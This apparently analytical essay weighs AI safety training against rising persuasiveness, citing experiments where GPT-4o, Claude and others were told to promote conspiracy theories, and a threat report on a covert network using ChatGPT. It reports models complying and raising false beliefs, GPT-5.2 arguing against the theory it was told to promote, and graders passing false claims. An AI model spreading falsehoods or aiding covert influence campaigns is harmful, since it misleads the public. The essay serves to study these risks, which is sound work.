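GPT-4o with OpenAI's standard safeguards promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the copy without them, and the small difference in their effects on belief could easily be due to chance. Both versions were about as good at raising belief in the theories as at lowering it.

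The instruction to use only accurate claims reduced the rise in belief by about 62%, although compliance fell by only 12%. When the model tried to build a case from true facts, it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory, and belief then fell by 14.4 points on average. In their discussion, Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to such cases, but their figures suggest that slightly more than half of the reduction came from weaker arguments in the conversations where the model did comply. The instruction barely affected GPT-4o's ability to talk people out of a theory. Belief fell by 11.0 points with the instruction and 12.9 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

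GPT-5.2 behaved much the same without the instruction. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and refused in another 16%. The product formula counts a refusal as zero harm, but these replies did enough good to outweigh the harm from the conversations where GPT-5.2 complied. The other three models in that study complied nearly every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice the effect of standard GPT-4o, a much larger gap than the one between the two GPT-4o versions in the British study, though the comparison is across separate experiments. Anyone GPT-5.2 turned down could have got what they wanted from Claude, Grok or Gemini without switching to a weaker model.

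Two results make the harm look smaller. The correction afterwards brought average belief below its starting point in the first two studies, though few people who read propaganda get an immediate, personal correction. In the fourth study, participants wrote mock social media posts and said how likely they were to share them. Arguing against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguing for it raised that share by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they believe, which would limit how far a false belief spreads from one conversation.

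### Requests that refusals don't reach

The best argument that safety gains offset greater persuasiveness is that compliance with harmful requests can fall almost to zero, while persuasiveness can't grow without limit. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 have near-zero compliance rates on the most dangerous topics. Greater persuasiveness also helps when a model is correcting a falsehood. If it strengthens arguments for and against conspiracy theories equally, the net effect depends on whether models argue for them or against them more often.

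Actual misuse also seems limited so far. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* quotes Anthropic's finding that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of Claude's use in 2024, and just over 1% in the weeks before the American election. But a small share of use can still matter, and developers can't see what people do with models they run on their own computers.

The best argument on the other side is that much persuasion concerns topics on which models may argue freely. Refusal training doesn't reduce compliance there at all, so any rise in persuasiveness adds to the total. Let *w* be the share of the original harm that came from requests the safety training covers. The rise in effect that cancels the safety gain is then

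$$g = \frac{1}{1-wx}$$

If all the harm came from requests that the training covers, persuasiveness would have to rise 5.6-fold to offset an 82% cut in harmful outputs on those requests. That threshold falls to 1.7-fold if half the harm came from them and to 1.09-fold if a tenth did. A 1.36-fold rise would outweigh the cut if less than about a third of the harm came from those requests.

Such persuasion also happens outside experiments. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts against new data centres in the United States while posing as Americans. Opposing a data centre is an ordinary opinion, so there is little reason for a model to refuse to write any single post. The problem was the hidden network behind the posts, and OpenAI banned the accounts to stop the network from using ChatGPT.

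The value of *w* depends partly on what counts as harm. An accurate argument for a higher minimum wage may leave people better informed, even if it changes many minds. Persuasion is more clearly harmful when the argument contains falsehoods. In the British study, the most persuasive settings produced six or seven false claims per conversation, and a grader looking for disallowed content could pass all of those conversations.

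Accuracy training could reach these cases because it applies to the claims in an answer, whatever the topic. GPT-4o's results with accurate claims suggest how much it might achieve, since persuasiveness would have to rise 2.6-fold to cancel that reduction. A propagandist can easily leave out an instruction to be accurate, so developers would have to train the behaviour into the model. A model can stay accurate even when allowed to invent evidence, as GPT-5.2 did, but this isn't yet the norm.

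Accurate claims can also mislead. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.5 points, about as much as it did overall. It could do this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Checking each claim separately wouldn't catch this, so training would also have to reward responses that give an accurate overall impression, which is harder to grade.

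On ordinary political issues, accuracy training might not make models much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims weren't what changed people's minds, and there are usually plenty of facts to support either side of a policy question. The training would then protect people from false beliefs but do little to limit the influence of whoever decides which side a chatbot argues.
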